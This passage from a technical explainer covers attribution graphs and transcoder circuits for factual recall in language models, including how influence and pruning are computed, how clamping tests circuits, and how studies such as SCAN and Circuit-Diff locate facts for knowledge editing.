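Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also can't explain them. It shows what moved from "Tower" to "of" but not why the model attended to "Tower". Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt". The graph for the next word connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it leaves out the important step, that the model attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before.

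The same gap can affect graphs of factual recall. If the words "stands in the city of" help determine where the model attends, the graph leaves out that part of their role. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affected the attention patterns.

### The weight of an edge

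An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ measures how much $s$ directly adds to the input of $t$. For two features of per-layer transcoders, the weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \,\bigl(e_t \cdot J\,d_s\bigr)$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J$ carries the decoder vector from the place where the source writes it to the place where the target reads. If both features are at the same token position, the residual stream carries the vector along unchanged, and this path alone gives the product $z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$ from the previous section. Attention adds further paths, and between different positions these are the only ones. $J$ is the sum over all of them, with each attention step contributing its recorded attention weight times its matrix.

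Suppose a subject feature at "Tower" has an activation of 2 and the decoder vector (1, 3). One attention head, a parallel unit in an attention layer, gives "Tower" an attention weight of 0.4 when it processes "of", and its matrix swaps the two entries of a vector. Leaving out normalization, the decoder vector arrives at "of" as 0.4 × (3, 1) = (1.2, 0.4). If a later feature at "of" has the encoder vector (1, −1), its dot product with the arriving vector is 0.8, and the edge has a weight of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If there were more heads or attention layers in between, the researcher would add up the results for every path.

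The formula needs small changes for the other nodes. An embedding or error node has a vector but no activation, so its vector replaces $z_s d_s$. When the target is an answer token, the encoder vector is replaced by the vector the model uses to score that token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. The edge then shows how much the source raises the score of "Paris" compared with an average token. When the source is a cross-layer feature, the edge is a sum over all the layers the feature writes to before the target reads.

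$J$ leaves out everything that passes through the MLP layers in between. If the subject feature activates a second feature, which then activates a third, the graph has one edge for each of these steps. The subject feature's direct edge to the third feature leaves out this indirect effect, so each effect appears only once. The edges into a feature, plus constant bias terms, add up exactly to the value that determines its activation.

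*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on choosing edit sites, derives the same kind of product differently. It starts with the change in the target when the source is removed, and estimates that change by multiplying the source's activation by the gradient of the target.

One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one target, whereas computing each edge separately would take far too long. The pass starts with the target's encoder vector and carries it back to every earlier layer and position. The dot product of the resulting vector with each source's output vector gives the edge. Computation time therefore grows with the number of targets. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced only the 7,500 most influential features of each prompt, updating their estimate of which features those were as the graph grew. With *circuit-tracer*,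 this took a few seconds for Qwen3-0.6B and a minute or two for Qwen3-14B.

The library can also trace the difference between two answers' scores. For an edit from Paris to Rome, a researcher could trace the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Features that raise all city names equally would then have no direct edge to the target, leaving the features that favor Paris in particular.

### Influence over all paths

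A feature's direct edge to the answer is a poor measure of its importance, because early features mostly act through later ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up a node's effects over all the paths from it to the answer. To make edges comparable, they first take absolute values and divide each edge by the total of all edges into the same target, so that each node's inputs add up to 1.

In the graph below, a subject feature responds to the Eiffel Tower, and a relation feature responds to "stands in the city of". Both activate a late feature that raises the score of "Paris".

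| Target | Source | Edge weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late feature | Subject feature | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Late feature | Relation feature | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Late feature | Error node | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Answer | Late feature | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Answer | Subject feature | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Answer | Error node | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Because the shares use absolute values, they don't show whether a source's effect is positive or negative. The error node with a weight of −1.2 inhibits the late feature but still gets a share of 0.2. A feature that strongly suppresses the answer would likewise count as influential.

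The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it. The relation feature has one path to the answer, so its influence is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The subject feature has a path through the late feature, with influence 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a direct edge of 0.1, for a total of 0.5. The late feature has only a direct edge, so its influence is 0.8.

Real graphs have too many paths to list, but matrix multiplication can add them all up. Let $A$ be the matrix of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. In the order subject, relation, late feature, answer, and without the error nodes,

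$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.24 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$A$ contains the paths with one edge and $A^2$ those with two. The bottom row of $A + A^2$ is (0.5, 0.24, 0.8, 0), which are the influences on the answer. In general, the influence of every node on every other node is

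$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The infinite sum of powers of $A$ converges because only finitely many of its terms are nonzero. Every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one, so in a model with $L$ MLP layers, the longest possible path goes from an embedding through one feature in each layer to the answer and has $L + 1$ edges. All powers of $A$ above $L + 1$ are therefore zero. In the example, $A^3$ is already zero.

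The closed form follows from multiplying out. If $A^{m+1} = 0$, then $(I - A)(I + A + \dots + A^m) = I - A^{m+1} = I$, so the sum in the second bracket is the inverse of $I - A$, and subtracting $I$ leaves $B$. Liu and colleagues state the formula for matrices with a norm below 1. That condition makes the sum converge even if the graph has loops, but a graph without loops doesn't need it. When a graph has several answer nodes, a feature's influence is the average of its influences on them, weighted by their probabilities.

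Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a feature's influence predicts the effect of switching it off in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct edge to the answer did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. They also measured how switching off features affected later features. This effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph, so influence is a good guide to which features matter but can be inaccurate for a particular one.

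### What the pruning threshold decides

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential part. They rank the nodes by influence and take the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total, which Ameisen and colleagues set at 80%. They then score each edge between the remaining nodes by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges that make up 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

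The influences of the three features in the example add up to 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.24 = 1.54. The late feature has 52% of this total, the subject feature 32% and the relation feature 16%. The late and subject features together reach 84%, so a threshold of 80% keeps them and drops the relation feature.

Yet the model can't determine that the answer should be a city without the words "stands in the city of". With different wording, the same subject could lead to the name of an engineer or a year. The pruned graph still looks like a plausible explanation of "Paris", but it doesn't separate the tower's location from the other facts the model stores about the tower. Someone who used the graph to choose edit sites might change features that respond to the Eiffel Tower in any context.

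A threshold of 90% would have kept all three features, so what counts as part of the circuit depends partly on a number the researcher chooses. Ameisen and colleagues call their own thresholds arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read. They report graphs at four thresholds for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The completeness score in the last column measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for.

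| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% removes three quarters of the nodes. That tradeoff suits someone reading the graph, but someone editing the model may need some of the 181 removed nodes. Thresholds vary across studies. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) by default keeps enough features to cover 95% of the influence, typically 200 to 700. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) uses 80% for features and 95% for edges.

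Small differences in the rule can also change which nodes are kept. Hanna and Ameisen keep the smallest set of top nodes that reaches the threshold. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold. In the example, that version would stop one node earlier and drop the subject feature too, because adding it takes the total from 52% to 84%, which is over the threshold. One node more or less hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

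The type of transcoder has a larger effect. Influence that passes through several features in a row counts once for each of them, so a long chain accounts for much of the total. Per-layer transcoders often produce such chains. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1.

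Suppose the subject feature in the example were a chain of three copies, each of which activates the next and passes on all its influence. Each copy would have an influence of 0.5, and the total would rise from 1.54 to 2.54. The relation feature's influence would still be 0.24, but its share would fall from 16% to 9%. A 90% threshold, which kept the relation feature before, would now drop it, even though its role had not changed. The same threshold can therefore give different circuits for the same fact, depending on the transcoder.

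### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an answer a graph's features account for.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error node. Since the inputs of every node add up to 1, all influence on the answer starts at an embedding or an error node. In the example, suppose that the subject and relation features get all their input from the embeddings of their own words. The subject's words then have an influence of 0.5 on the answer and the relation's words 0.24, so the replacement score is 0.74. The remaining 0.26 comes from error nodes, with 0.1 reaching the answer directly and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 through the late feature.

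The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of the input that doesn't come from error nodes, and it averages these shares with the nodes' influences as weights. The answer itself has a weight of 1:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 1}{1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.24} = \frac{2.28}{2.54} \approx 0.90$$

The completeness score is more lenient than the replacement score, because a node with partly unexplained inputs still gets credit for the rest. To score a pruned graph, researchers treat the nodes they have removed as errors. In the example, removing the relation feature lowers the replacement score from 0.74 to 0.50 and the completeness score from 0.90 to 0.78. A reader can tell from these drops that something important is missing, but not that it was the relation.

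The completeness and replacement scores can differ a great deal on real prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compared pruned graphs from a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder, each with 10 million features, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone". The cross-layer graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The per-layer graph had a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37.

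Path length probably explains much of this gap. In the same 18-layer research model, the average path from a token to the answer was 2.3 edges long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from error nodes, 0.8² = 64% of the influence remains traceable after two steps, but only 0.8⁴ = 41% after four. A per-layer graph can therefore explain each step almost as well as a cross-layer graph and still trace less of the answer back to the tokens.

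However, both scores describe the replacement model. To find out whether the original model depends on a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes.

### Testing a circuit by clamping features

Clamping a feature means setting its activation to a chosen value and running the model again. With a per-layer transcoder, the researcher changes the list of activations from $z$ to $z'$ and adds

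$$\Delta = W_{dec}\,(z' - z)$$

to the output of the original MLP layer. In the earlier example, feature 1 had an activation of 1 and the decoder vector (0, 3). Clamping it to zero changes the layer's output from (1.2, 2.9) to (1.2, −0.1). The transcoder's error stays in the output, so the change concerns only this feature.

We can use the graph to predict what happens if the researcher clamps the relation feature to zero. The late feature in the table receives 3.0 + 1.8 − 1.2 = 3.6, and we can assume that this is also its activation. Without the relation feature's 1.8, its activation should fall to 1.8. Its contribution to "Paris" should then fall from 4.0 to 2.0, and the total score of "Paris" from 5.0 to 3.0. The relation feature, which an 80% threshold removed, would thus account for 40% of the answer's score. If the real model behaves this way, the relation feature belongs in the circuit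 regardless of its rank.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues used clamping in *circuit-tracer* to reproduce an earlier result about facts that take two steps to recall. They gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a group of features for Texas, and the graph for a matching prompt about Oakland contained a group for California. They then multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 on the Dallas prompt and set the California features to ten times their original value. Before the change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. Afterwards, its top answer was "Sacramento", with 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.

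This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital. But the factors of −4 and 10 are far outside the normal range, so the test is better evidence that these features *can* control the answer than of how much they normally contribute. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often has too little effect and that they usually had to reverse them. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They also tend to clamp groups of features with similar roles, because several features often do the same job.

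Cross-layer features are harder to clamp because adding the change at every layer that a feature writes to could count the same effect twice. The computation in one layer may already depend on the change in the layer before. Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute the changed MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and let the model run freely only after the last of these layers. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features within the range, so it includes knock-on effects but also lets transcoder errors build up. *circuit-tracer* uses iterative patching by default. For the Dallas prompt, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues used constrained patching on layers 16 to 21.

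If a graph contains a chain from feature A to feature B to feature C to the answer, switching off A will nearly always weaken B. This doesn't count as evidence for the graph, because with the attention patterns frozen, the effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the way researchers calculate the edge. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the real test is whether C and the answer then change as the graph predicts.

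Hanna and Ameisen tested such a chain in the Qwen3 models with prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it, and the graphs contained features for "accountant" that fed into features for the article. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. On prompts where a model had wrongly preferred "a", raising these features to five times their activation made "an" much more likely, while doing the same to random features did not help.

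They then repeated the test with all other features frozen, so that the "accountant" features could affect the answer only directly. The effects became much weaker, and raising the features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through intermediate features, as the graphs had indicated.

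## What the circuit for a single fact contains

Experiments on whole layers produced an account of how a model recalls facts before anyone traced facts through transcoder features. Transcoder circuits mostly fit that account and show in more detail what the model represents at each step. The circuit for a single fact also contains many features that serve a whole family of facts, such as people's native languages, so someone who wants to change only that fact has to work out which features are specific to it.

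### Recall in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. To find out when information reaches the final token, they blocked that token's attention to certain earlier positions, a few neighboring layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

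Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45% in earlier layers. The final token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject, regardless of their order in the sentence.

By that point, the residual stream at the subject's last token contains much more than the answer. Geva and colleagues converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary and examined the top 50 tokens. Excluding common words, up to nearly half of these tokens in the middle and upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL ranked "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark" near the top. When the researchers set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position, the share of related tokens fell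 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

The model still has to select one of these attributes. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector at the final token whose top token was the eventual answer. MLP layers did so in only 31%. At the subject's last token, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention selected it from many candidates rather than copying the highest-ranked one. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject's name to the answer. Part of a fact may therefore be in the attention weights, which ROME and MEMIT leave unchanged.

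On this account, the model collects facts about the Eiffel Tower at the token "Tower", brings the concept of a city to the token "of", and then uses attention to select "Paris". An edit at "Tower" therefore acts after the model has gathered many facts about the tower but before it selects one.

Geva and colleagues point out that converting a vector into a ranking of tokens is only an approximation, especially in early layers. Their attention result also leaves about 30% of prompts unexplained.

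### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known circuit for factual recall answers a two-step question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin" with 98% probability. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues later reproduced this circuit in Gemma 2 2B.

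Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. They labeled each important feature based on the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes, then manually grouped features with similar roles.

| Group | What its features have in common | What the group does in this circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | respond to Dallas | activates the Texas group |
| State | respond to "state" | helps to activate the Texas group |
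| Capital | respond to the word or idea "capital", some in several languages | activates the "say a capital" group |
| Texas | respond to various topics connected with Texas | promotes "Austin", directly and through the "say Austin" group |
| Say a capital | promote the names of capitals | promotes "Austin" in the same two ways |
| Say Austin | promote "Austin" | promotes "Austin" directly |

The graph also has a direct connection from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features. So the model seems to combine two-step recall with a shortcut, perhaps because Dallas and Austin often occur together in text.

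In the graph, the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is represented by the Texas and "say a capital" groups jointly promoting "Austin", not by any single group. This makes it hard to pick a feature to edit. Changing what the Texas features write could affect other questions about Texas, and changing the "say Austin" features could affect other prompts that "Austin" completes. Even individual features have wider uses. One Texas feature responds to law and government in the state, and one "say Austin" feature responds to landmarks in central Texas.

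The researchers checked the graph against the original model by inhibiting one group at a time, clamping its features to a negative multiple of their activations. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting the capital features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas group largely unchanged.

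They then replaced Texas with another place. For each replacement, they took the features from a matching prompt, such as one about the state containing Oakland, and activated them on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features at −2 times their activation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Place that replaced Texas | Factor for its features | New top answer | Probability |
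|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

Lindsey and colleagues did not change the "capital" and "say a capital" features in any of these tests, so the same features can help produce at least six different answers. Places other than US states needed a larger factor, and the researchers suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into a circuit built around a state.

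One-step questions can also have several routes to the answer. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route to "basketball" started from features for Jordan himself, and another started from the word "sport" and promoted the names of sports in general. Editing only the features on the Jordan route would leave the general route in place, while editing the general route could change the answers for other athletes.

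These circuits were chosen from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Finding out what is typical would require building circuits for many facts without choosing the ones that are easy to read.

### Where the features lie in 1,000 circuits

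*SCAN*, by Liu and colleagues, uses attribution graphs to choose where to edit. They traced the first 1,000 CounterFact cases in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B with per-layer transcoders and recorded the layer and token position of every feature that remained after pruning.

About half of the features were at the final token, and more than 75% were at either that token or the subject's last token. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", these two tokens are "of" and "Tower".

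The features also formed two peaks across the model's layers, one in the early layers, mainly from the subject's last token, and one in the middle-to-late layers, mainly from the final token. Liu and colleagues conclude that early MLP layers identify the subject and later ones combine it with the relation to find the answer. This agrees with the results from blocking attention. Lindsey and colleagues often saw a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where their pruned graphs had features in all layers at the final token but usually only in the earlier layers at other positions.

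However, this survey counts features without weighting them by influence, so ten weak features at "of" count for more than one strong feature at "Tower". Per-layer transcoders also produce chains of similar features, which add to the count, probably most at the final token, which remains relevant up to the last layer.

The survey also can't show whether attention or MLP layers select the answer, because it counts only features, and attention heads appear only within the edges of these graphs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention. If that holds for Qwen3-8B, the 1,000 circuits could leave out an important part of its recall and still have the same two peaks as Gemma's.

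### Features that many facts share

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between general and specific features with two prompts about native Dutch speakers, "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" and "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of". The circuits for both prompts contain feature 13366 in layer 19 and feature 410 in layer 24.

The researchers compared these features' decoder vectors with the vectors that the model uses to score each token, to see what the features contribute to the answer. The layer 19 feature most strongly promotes "Spanish", "English", "Arabic", "bahasa" and "Hindi". The layer 24 feature promotes "Korean", "Japanese", "Indonesian", "Vietnamese" and "Russian". Dutch is in neither list. These features seem to make the model answer with a language, much as the "say a capital" group makes it answer with a capital, and something else in the circuit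 has to determine which language. Changing the decoder vector of feature 13366 to make the model say that Stieltjes spoke French could also affect its answers about Lijphart and everyone else whose language it recalls through this feature.

Neither feature was active anywhere in the two men's names. Liu and colleagues therefore suspected that the features specific to a fact were at the subject, and they tested this by comparing circuits for different prompts. They measured the overlap of two sets of features $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard score:

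$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have ten features each and share four, they contain 16 different features in all, and the score is 4/16 = 0.25. This value served as the threshold. A pair of prompts should score above it if they express the same fact and below it if they are about different subjects.

Each edit prompt was compared with a rephrasing and with a CounterFact locality prompt, under four rules for choosing which features to count. Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs that fall on the correct side of the threshold.

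| Model | Features counted | Overlap with rephrasing | Accuracy | Overlap with locality prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 0.258 | 0.421 | 0.297 | 0.409 |
| | Active at the subject's last token | 0.594 | 0.992 | 0.162 | 0.931 |
| | Not active at the final token | 0.346 | 0.689 | 0.151 | 0.880 |
| | Both conditions | 0.574 | 0.978 | 0.094 | 0.955 |
| Gemma 2 2B | All | 0.251 | 0.414 | 0.300 | 0.404 |
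| | Active at the subject's last token | 0.509 | 0.938 | 0.153 | 0.921 |
| | Not active at the final token | 0.312 | 0.573 | 0.160 | 0.861 |
| | Both conditions | 0.491 | 0.926 | 0.118 | 0.938 |

With all features included, the comparison does worse than guessing because, in both models, a circuit overlaps more with the circuit for a different subject than with the circuit for a rephrasing of the same fact. This makes sense if about half of the features are at the final token. The locality prompt has the same relation and original answer, so features that promote language names, or "Dutch" itself, can appear in both circuits. A rephrasing changes the words around the subject and probably some of the features that respond to them.

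Counting only features active at the subject's last token raises the accuracy for rephrasings in Qwen3-8B from 0.421 to 0.992, and for locality prompts from 0.409 to 0.931. The results for Gemma 2 2B are nearly as good. Leaving out features active at the final token helps much less with rephrasings. Liu and colleagues conclude that the information specific to an edit is mainly at the subject's last token.

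### The fact or only its subject?

The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the only systematic difference between rephrasings and CounterFact locality prompts is that locality prompts change the subject. Both keep the relation and the original answer. Features that only identified Stieltjes would therefore pass the test as well as features that encoded his native language.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need pairs of prompts with the same subject but different relations, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by". If the features at the subject's last token are specific to one fact, the two circuits should overlap little there. If they represent the subject, the overlap should be about as high as between two phrasings of the same prompt.

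Liu and colleagues do mention one prompt of this kind, though they describe it as a rephrasing. They report that "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes was born in" doesn't activate the two language features. But this prompt is about his birthplace, so we would expect language features to stay off. The result is no evidence that they would also stay off for a rewording of the prompt about his native language. They also don't give the overlap at the subject's last token for the birthplace prompt.

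A high overlap is also to be expected because the relation comes after the subject in both prompts about the Eiffel Tower, so the same features are active at "Tower", with the same activations. The circuits can differ at this position only because pruning keeps the features that influence each prompt's answer. Pruning might keep a feature for structures in Paris when the question is about the city and remove it when the question is about the designer, but it would probably keep a feature for the tower itself in both circuits.

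In "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is", the relation ("mother tongue") comes before the name instead of after it. Attention can therefore bring the relation to the subject's last token, where a feature could respond to the combination of person and relation. CounterFact mixes both word orders, and a separate overlap score for each would show whether this happens.

Nearly half of the top tokens at this position relate to the subject, which is consistent with two kinds of representation. The model might represent "Marvel" and "armor" with separate features that an editor could change one at a time. Or it might use a single Iron Man feature whose decoder vector promotes both, which would make it much harder to change one attribute without disturbing the others. In that case, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome might also change the model's output about who designed it.

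### Circuits of attention heads and whole layers

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also builds circuits for facts, but without transcoders. Apart from the input and output, each node is an attention head or an entire MLP layer. These circuits therefore show attention heads, which transcoder graphs represent only within their edges, but they don't divide MLP layers into features.

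To decide which connections belong to a circuit, the researchers cut one connection $e$ at a time by setting what it carries to zero. They then measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer $o$:

$$S(e) = \log P(o) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o)$$

If the fall was below a chosen threshold, they removed the connection for good and moved on to the next.

One example is the circuit for "The official language of France is" in GPT-2 medium. In layer 14, one attention head attends to the words for the relation and outputs tokens such as "language". Another head in the same layer attends to "France" and moves information from there to the final token. The MLP in layer 17 combines the outputs of these two heads, and "French" becomes the top token. Heads in layers 18 and 20 then help raise its probability further.

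The output of the head that attends to "France" already contains "French". Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the head extracts the answer from the subject's position, as Geva and colleagues described, rather than only passing on the country's name for the MLP layer to look up. But they found that the rank of the right answer improved gradually through the early and middle layers, whereas Geva and colleagues place extraction in the upper layers. The components that handle a fact were spread over many layers in GPT-2 medium and large, but were more concentrated in TinyLlama, a small model with a newer architecture.

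Yao and colleagues tested the circuits by running them with all other connections removed. They built one circuit for each of 14 kinds of knowledge and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. With less than 10% of the connections, the circuits in GPT-2 medium averaged 73% accuracy on the facts used to build them, compared with 98% for the full model. The circuits for capital cities and for countries' languages reached 100%, but the one for the countries of landmarks reached 60% and the one for the color of a fruit's inside only 20%.

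Yao and colleagues also tested the circuits on facts they had not used to build them. The circuit for countries' languages got 75% of these right, compared with 16% for the full model and none for random circuits of the same size. They suggest that other parts of the model add noise that keeps the correct answer out of the top ten predictions.

A circuit that works for countries it was not built from must contain components that handle the relation in general. It can easily contain them because each MLP node includes everything the layer stores about France and every other country. The test doesn't show how much country-specific information the circuit contains. A circuit that mostly promoted the names of widely spoken languages could often get the right one into its top ten without using any information about the country. To change the language of France alone, an editor would still have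 to find what distinguishes France from other countries inside those MLP layers and attention heads.

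## Locating a fact by editing it and comparing two graphs

An attribution graph for one prompt mixes features specific to Paris with features that would help answer any question about a city. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026), a preprint, tries to separate them by comparing graphs from before and after an edit that makes the model answer "Rome". Features for Paris should become less active after the edit, and features for Rome should become active. Features that make the model name some city should be about as active in both graphs.

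Circuit-Diff keeps the prompt the same and changes only the weights. Researchers can get a similar contrast by comparing two prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, but those prompts differ in their words as well as their answers.

### The five steps

Friedman and Song used Gemma 2 2B and a released cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features. They first edited each fact with MEMIT, which changes the output matrices of several MLP layers. They chose layers 3 to 10 by causal tracing and put only one new fact into each copy of the model.

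The second step is to build the two graphs on the same prompt with the same transcoder. Each feature then has the same encoder and decoder vectors in both graphs, so its activations are comparable. The researchers trace influence from a single answer in each graph, "Paris" in the first and "Rome" in the second, instead of averaging it over several likely answers.

The third step measures how far each feature moved at each token position. If $a_A$ is its activation before the edit and $a_B$ its activation afterwards, the normalized movement is

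$$\delta = \frac{a_B - a_A}{\max(a_A, a_B)}$$

In the preprint, a feature has "appeared" if it was off before the edit and on afterwards ($\delta = 1$), and "disappeared" if it was on before and off afterwards ($\delta = -1$). Values of $\delta$ in between count as increases or decreases.

This measure treats a barely active feature like a strongly active one, since going from 0 to 0.1 also gives $\delta = 1$. The fourth step therefore filters out small changes. The researchers run the edited and unedited models on CounterFact's neighboring prompts, such as the one about the Louvre, whose answers the edit should not change. They record how much each activation differs between the two models and take the 99th percentile as a threshold. On the edited prompt, they keep only features whose activation changed by more than this threshold.

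The last step ranks the remaining features by $|\delta| \times |\Delta I|$, where $\Delta I$ is the change in a feature's influence on the answer. It lists features that rose separately from features that fell. The table shows four invented features, with a floor of 0.5.

| Feature | Activation before and after | δ | Influence before and after | Score | Above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
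| 1 | 0, then 3 | 1 | 0, then 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |
| 2 | 4, then 1 | −0.75 | 0.30, then 0.10 | 0.15 | yes |
| 3 | 2, then 0 | −1 | 0.25, then 0 | 0.25 | yes |
| 4 | 0, then 0.1 | 1 | 0, then 0.02 | 0.02 | no |

For features 1, 3 and 4, the score is the feature's influence in the one graph where it is active. An inactive feature has no influence, so $\Delta I$ equals the influence in the other graph, and multiplying by 1 leaves it unchanged. Friedman and Song report that $|\delta|$ is 1 for nearly every feature that moved. In practice, Circuit-Diff therefore ranks features by influence but leaves out most of those active in both graphs, and its usefulness depends on whether leaving them out helps.

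### How much of the graph one edit changes

Across 500 CounterFact edits, 94.4% of the features in the graph after the edit were new, and 27.2% of those in the graph before it had disappeared. The list of new features included nearly the whole graph, so it couldn't locate the fact. The floor reduced the shares of new and missing features to 14.0% and 3.2%.

The percentages also imply that the second graph is much larger than the first. Features active in both graphs make up 72.8% of the first but only 5.6% of the second, so the second must have about 13 times as many active features. This estimate is rough because the percentages summarize 500 different edits. If it is about right, the 14.0% that pass the floor are still nearly twice as many as all the features in the original graph, and only the list of lost features is short.

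One new fact can't need that many new features. MEMIT probably pushes the residual stream at the subject's last token outside the range the transcoder was trained on, which makes many features respond weakly. The floor seems to remove many of these. Features that rose were less common among the second graph's most influential features than in that graph as a whole, while features that passed the floor were two to three times as common there. Friedman and Song say they have not systematically tuned the percentile that sets the floor.

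### Clamping the features that moved

Friedman and Song tested whether the selected features can change the answer by clamping them in the unedited model on 24 CounterFact edits. For features that had risen, they used multiples of the feature's activation and checked whether the new answer's score went up. For features that had fallen, they used zero or negative multiples and checked whether the old answer's score went down. They tried several strengths and layer ranges for each group of features and used the best result, so the effect sizes are optimistic.

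They compared each group with an equally large group of the graph's most influential features, whether or not those had moved. The table gives the results for the top 5% of each list, measured in centered logits (a token's score minus the average score over the vocabulary).

| Test | Floor | Circuit-Diff | Plain influence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | no | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| | yes | +8.16 | +4.94 |
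| Lower the old answer | no | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| | yes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was clearly better at finding features that raise the new answer. The floor makes this result stronger than it looks. A median of only 13% of the features that rose passed the floor, so the researchers clamped about an eighth as many features as they would have without it, and still kept more than four fifths of the effect. Without the floor, the top 5% is a large group. If these 24 edits resemble the other 500, that group contains more than half as many features as the whole original graph.

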